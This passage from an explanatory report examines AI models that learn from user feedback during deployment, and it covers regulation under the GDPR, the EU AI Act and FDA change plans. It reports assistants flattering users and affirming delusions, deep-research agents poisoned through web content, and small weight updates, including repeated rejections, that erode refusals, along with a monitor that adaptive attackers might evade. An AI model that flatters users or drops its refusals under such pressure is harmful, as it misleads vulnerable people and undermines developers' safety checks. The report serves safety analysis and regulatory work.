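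Feedback logs contain many such possible cues, including names, projects and writing habits. Replay, which Kongsilp's system used every night, adds older examples of the same task. It could in principle strengthen the link between a bad lesson and one user's cue, although neither study tested this. Clarke and colleagues trained only two small language models, mostly with LoRA, on purpose-built data, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

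Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents could design further training that reduced several known failures, including sycophancy. It did not test whether the improvements last through a lot of reinforcement learning on other tasks, and a system that keeps training on approval would expose them to that kind of training.

### Flattery and attacks through text

Keeping the weights fixed avoids these training problems, but a model can still flatter its users. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the model sided with a third of the at-fault posters before any training on validation-seekers. Asking it to be honest lowered this share by less than 4 percentage points, so users can't rely on such a request to stop the flattery.

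Flattery can also get worse during a conversation without any change to the model's weights. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve users' well-being, cites reports of "delusional spirals", in which users voiced fear or uncertainty about what they were experiencing and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. Each affirmation stays in the context for the next reply, and some users took it as further evidence.

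Stored notes can extend the problem to later conversations. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general increase. A note such as "likes encouragement" may be true, but a model that reads it before every answer may encourage a bad plan. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, training had created the harmful behaviour, and the description of the user in the context triggered it.

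Hostile text can reach a model without anyone voting on an answer, because an assistant may read a false claim or a planted instruction on a web page, in a document or in a saved note. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) concerns this risk for agents that search the web and write reports. One misleading page can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it, so harm through context can extend beyond one conversation. But someone who finds the page or note can remove it.

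### How far a bad lesson spreads

| Where the change is kept | Who is exposed | How much one user's feedback counts |
|---|---|---|
| A reset update | The user in that conversation | It is the only feedback |
| A personal adapter | One user, for as long as the adapter is in use | It is nearly all of the feedback |
| Shared weights | Everyone who uses that version | Usually very little, unless many votes push the same way |

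The effects of a weight update may last even if the weights are reset when the conversation ends. The user may go to the airport without a ticket, and the developer may later train on the log of a conversation in which the user seemed satisfied at the end.

A personal adapter puts fewer people at risk than shared weights but protects them less. In shared training, feedback from candid users can partly offset feedback from those who want validation. If an adapter learns only from someone who rewards agreement, no other feedback offsets theirs. Williams and colleagues expected user-specific adapters to worsen the effects they found, although they did not test any. The user is also unlikely to complain about a model that seems unusually understanding, and nobody else sees its answers.

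Updating shared weights can do the most damage. If a service has 10 million users and 2% of them reward harmful encouragement, a model that learns to target those users puts 200,000 people at risk. Because many people use the same version and can compare its answers, they are likely to notice a change in how it treats everyone. OpenAI, for example, began to withdraw the GPT-4o update within four days. A change that affects only 2% of users could last much longer, because the other 98% would see nothing unusual.

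## Testing, undoing and regulating a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model before release partly to find problems that most users would never notice. Their results describe the weights they tested, so when ROSA changes some of those weights after a user rejects an answer, the next answer comes from an untested model. A service with a million such conversations a day would create at least that many untested models. Most would differ only slightly from the original, so the earlier test results would often still be a good guide, but it is hard to know when they would be misleading.

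### Untested text and untested weights

Pre-release tests can miss some of a model's behavior even if its weights stay fixed and corrections are kept as text, because nobody can test every possible context. For example, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt before it replaced any weights, and a careless edit could have made the flattery worse.

Text is easier to investigate, however. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer, the developer can read the conversation, rerun it through the same weights, and remove one message at a time to find the cause. After a weight update, the developer also needs the changed weights, and a system that resets them has thrown them away. ROSA's adapter for Qwen3-8B takes about 0.3 MB, so a million would take about 310 GB. With the saved adapter, the developer could reproduce the answer, but could not tell from the adapter's numbers why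 the model gave it.

A change to shared weights is present in every conversation, even when it has no visible effect. A bad note or web page can also mislead many people, but only in conversations that include it.

### Can a small update weaken refusals?

Wei and colleagues checked ROSA for side effects with a test of general knowledge and a measure of how well the model predicts Wikipedia text. A model could do as well as before on both and still become more willing to help with dangerous requests.

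Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, measured refusals directly. For each request, they trained the model for a few gradient steps to better predict the request's words, had it answer, and then restored its original weights. They used 50 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of the ten answers was unsafe.

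| Model and what the training changed | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, all weights | 2 | 0 | 24 | 20 | 22 |
| Gemma 7B, all weights | 10 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B, LoRA adapter | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B, LoRA adapter | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B, LoRA adapter | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Across all seven models, the average rose from 4% to 17% with LoRA. The 17% probably comes from using the number of steps that did the most harm to each model, since most results in the table are lower. A single request accounts for two percentage points, so the small changes mean little. The two largest models barely changed, but Antonelli and colleagues did not tune the training settings for them.

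Gemma and Qwen3 8B seem to recover with more steps, but some of the lower figures may come from nonsense answers rather than refusals. Too much training on one request can make a model write nonsense, which the researchers counted as safe.

In these runs, the request itself was the only attempt to cause harm through the training. When an attacker also chose the training material, the damage was far greater, even in the largest models.

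Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training LoRA adapters on grade-school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes this kind of damage to the disruption of a mechanism on the model's output side that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. If that is right, restricting ROSA's changes to the end of the model does not by itself protect refusals.

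These experiments trained models to make certain text more likely. None tested ROSA, which makes a rejected answer less likely. This could be safer when the rejected answer is a faulty proof, but it poses a direct risk when the answer is a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.98, and the user keeps replying "Wrong". If all refusals counted as one answer, ROSA's target policy with β = 1 would lower that probability to 0.47 after four rejections and 0.25 after five. The real effect could be much smaller, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and each target covers only one wording. A developer could avoid the problem by skipping the update whenever the rejected answer is a refusal. But if the model wrongly refused a harmless request, the user could then correct it only through the conversation text.

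### What each safeguard catches

The simplest safeguard is to reset the weights by default. This stops errors from building up over weeks and keeps one user's feedback from affecting other users, but it doesn't protect against bad answers the model gives before the reset. All the weight changes in the experiment by Antonelli and colleagues were temporary, yet they made several models give unsafe answers to more requests. The reset should delete the adapter or reload a saved copy of the weights, because subtracting the update can leave small rounding errors.

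If a correction has to last, giving each user a separate adapter keeps it from affecting other people, but those people also cannot notice any fault in it.

A developer can limit how far any adapter moves the model. It is better to measure that distance as KL divergence from the original model than from the model at the previous turn, which ROSA's penalty uses. But this measure is an average, so it can hide a large change on a rare type of request. If a model's refusal rate for one type of request falls from 98% to 57%, the divergence on the choice to refuse is about 1. If that type makes up one request in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average is 0.001, the same as Wei and colleagues measured after ten updates. The developer therefore needs to measure the divergence separately on requests that the model should refuse.

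A more direct safeguard is to run a fixed set of tests before accepting an update. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a suitable set, with 420 harmful requests and 350 harmless ones. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Another language model judges the answers, because a search for typical refusal phrases misses refusals when fine-tuning has changed the model's style.

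Generating 770 test answers would take about 96 seconds at the roughly eight requests a second that S-LoRA handled on one GPU. That is practical for a nightly adapter, but during a conversation the user would have to wait that long after every rejection, on top of the time for the update. Testing with twenty harmful requests would take only 2.5 seconds, but an adapter that gives unsafe answers to 5% of such requests would pass with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

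Antonelli and colleagues propose a faster check. The provider keeps a private collection of harmful texts and measures how well the model predicts them before and after the update. If the texts have become much more predictable, the system flags the update. The model only has to read the texts, which is much quicker than writing answers. Qwen3-8B would read 5,000 tokens once in less than a second on the GPU assumed in the earlier cost example.

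This check caught most of the attacks in the study with few false alarms, but Antonelli and colleagues expect that attackers who adapt to it could get around it. It also tests only for harmful text, so it would miss an adapter that had learned to flatter or become worse at French.

A developer who keeps updates should save each adapter as a numbered version, along with the feedback that produced it and its test results. When a problem appears, the system can restore an earlier version. Kongsilp's training loop could not do this, and restoring the best earlier adapter would have preserved much of what the model had learned.

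Choosing which version to restore can be difficult. In several of Kongsilp's runs, the damage began with lessons from the first night, so going back only a few days could restore an adapter that already contained them. The developer also has to remove the bad examples from the store used for replay. Rolling back the model doesn't undo the effects of its past mistakes, such as an email it sent or a flight it failed to book.

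### Deleting one person's influence

Rolling back to an earlier version also discards everything the model has learned since then, including from other people, so it is a poor way to remove one person's data.

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the processing depends. There are exceptions, including for legal claims. The EU's AI Act does not replace these rights, under Article 2(7) of the amended text published as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

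To remove a saved note, the developer deletes the note and any copies. To remove a personal adapter, they delete the adapter, its earlier versions and the conversations used to train it. If an update has been reset, its change to the weights is already gone and only the logs remain.

Removing one person's influence is much harder when users share the same weights. The developer can delete that person's conversations, but the weights will still reflect them, mixed with everyone else's. The developer could also record each update and subtract that person's, but this would not fully remove their influence. Suppose Anna's feedback changes how the model answers Ben, and the model is updated again when Ben complains about the new answer. Subtracting Anna's update would leave Ben's in place, even though he would not have made that complaint without hers.

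The only sure way to delete a person's data from a model is to return to the weights from before it was used and retrain without it. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, deleting month-old feedback would mean repeating about 144 rounds of training. Even then, the later feedback would concern answers from versions that had learned from the deleted data, so the developer could not recreate the model that would have existed without it. Developers can plan for deletion by training separate adapters on separate groups of users, so that a deletion request affects only one group's adapter, but each adapter then learns from less data.

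Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch, often by training it further to make that data less likely. This can hide information without removing it. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues compressed models after unlearning by storing each weight in only four bits. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Rounding the weights during compression can erase the small changes that unlearning made. Newer methods may do better, but a developer should test whether the information comes back before telling a user that it is gone.

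The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that whether a model's weights count as personal data depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. A preference for `bw` trained into a model with millions of users probably identifies no one. An adapter trained every night on one person's conversations is more likely to count as personal data, especially if its file name includes the account number.

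### The EU rules on systems that keep learning

The strictest parts of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. After the amendments of July 2026, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

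Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that any biased outputs influence the system's later input, and must take measures against such feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool might rank older applicants too low. Recruiters then see fewer of them and approve the shortlists, and the tool trains on approvals that reflect its own bias, much as Kongsilp's model trained on its own failures. Article 15(5) separately calls for measures against data poisoning, where appropriate.

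Before release, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs another after a "substantial modification", a later change that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an official explanatory passage, adds that the provider must also have assessed these changes in advance.

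A provider cannot know in advance what each user will reject, so it cannot list the resulting weights. It could describe the update rule, what the rule may change and by how much. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), supports this reading, concluding that learning from user interactions may fall within the exception if the provider anticipated and assessed it and performance stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. That gives providers a reason to describe the planned changes broadly.

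How broadly they may do so is not yet settled. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, when CERRE published its paper. By October, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

CERRE also describes a weakness in assessing one system at a time. In its example, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they get worse afterwards. The second system sets its alarm threshold using the first one's risk score. When the first system's provider improves it under an approved plan, the meaning of its scores changes, and the alarm becomes less reliable even though nobody has changed the second system.

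### The US approach to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a plan for future changes when it applies to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

- the modifications the maker intends to make;
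- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker does not need a new submission for each change the plan covers. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months, test it on a fixed set of scans, and release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), suggests that such plans could be particularly useful for devices designed to change over time.

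This fits retraining between releases well, because there is time to validate each version. A nightly adapter could also fit if the tests ran automatically and the system kept the old adapter whenever the new one failed. The plan would have to specify those tests in advance.

### A weight change that lasts one conversation

Neither set of rules was written for an update like ROSA's, and neither applies to every assistant. The table gives the most likely interpretation of the rules for two kinds of update.

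| Rule | Update kept for later conversations | Update reset after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 15(4), high-risk systems | Covered | Unclear |
| EU Article 43(4), high-risk systems | No new assessment if the provider planned and assessed the change | Probably the same |
| FDA change control plan, medical devices | Can be covered if the plan includes suitable validation | Unclear |

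It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" under Article 15(4) if it forgets everything at the end of each conversation. One could argue that it does not, because the next user gets the weights the provider assessed. But a biased answer can still influence the next answer in the same conversation, and a recruiter may choose a whole shortlist in one conversation. A cautious provider would therefore assume the rule applies.

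A medical device that updates its weights during a conversation is hard to validate because each set of weights exists for only a few minutes, too short a time for a clinical test. The maker could instead validate the update procedure by simulating thousands of conversations before release and checking the worst results. Whether that would be enough probably depends on the device, since an error in the wording of a patient leaflet is easier to tolerate than an error in a drug dose.

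The user's employer can also become responsible. Suppose a retailer buys a hiring tool and adds in-conversation updates that the vendor did not plan for. If the updates affect the tool's compliance with the Act, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of the modified system, and the retailer would then need a new conformity assessment.

Most conversations with a general assistant fall outside these rules. The Seaborn user's assistant is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, and CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. The Act has separate rules for the models behind such assistants. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, Commission guidance from July 2025 treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the change is significant.

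The guidance uses computing power as an indicator, with a threshold of one third of the amount used to train the original model. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if a ROSA update used all of its 28 seconds at 100 trillion operations a second, the speed assumed in the earlier cost example, it would take about 200 million updates to reach the threshold. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to the risk from small, targeted changes, which can weaken refusals at a tiny fraction of the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidance specifies who must ensure that a model modified below the threshold complies.
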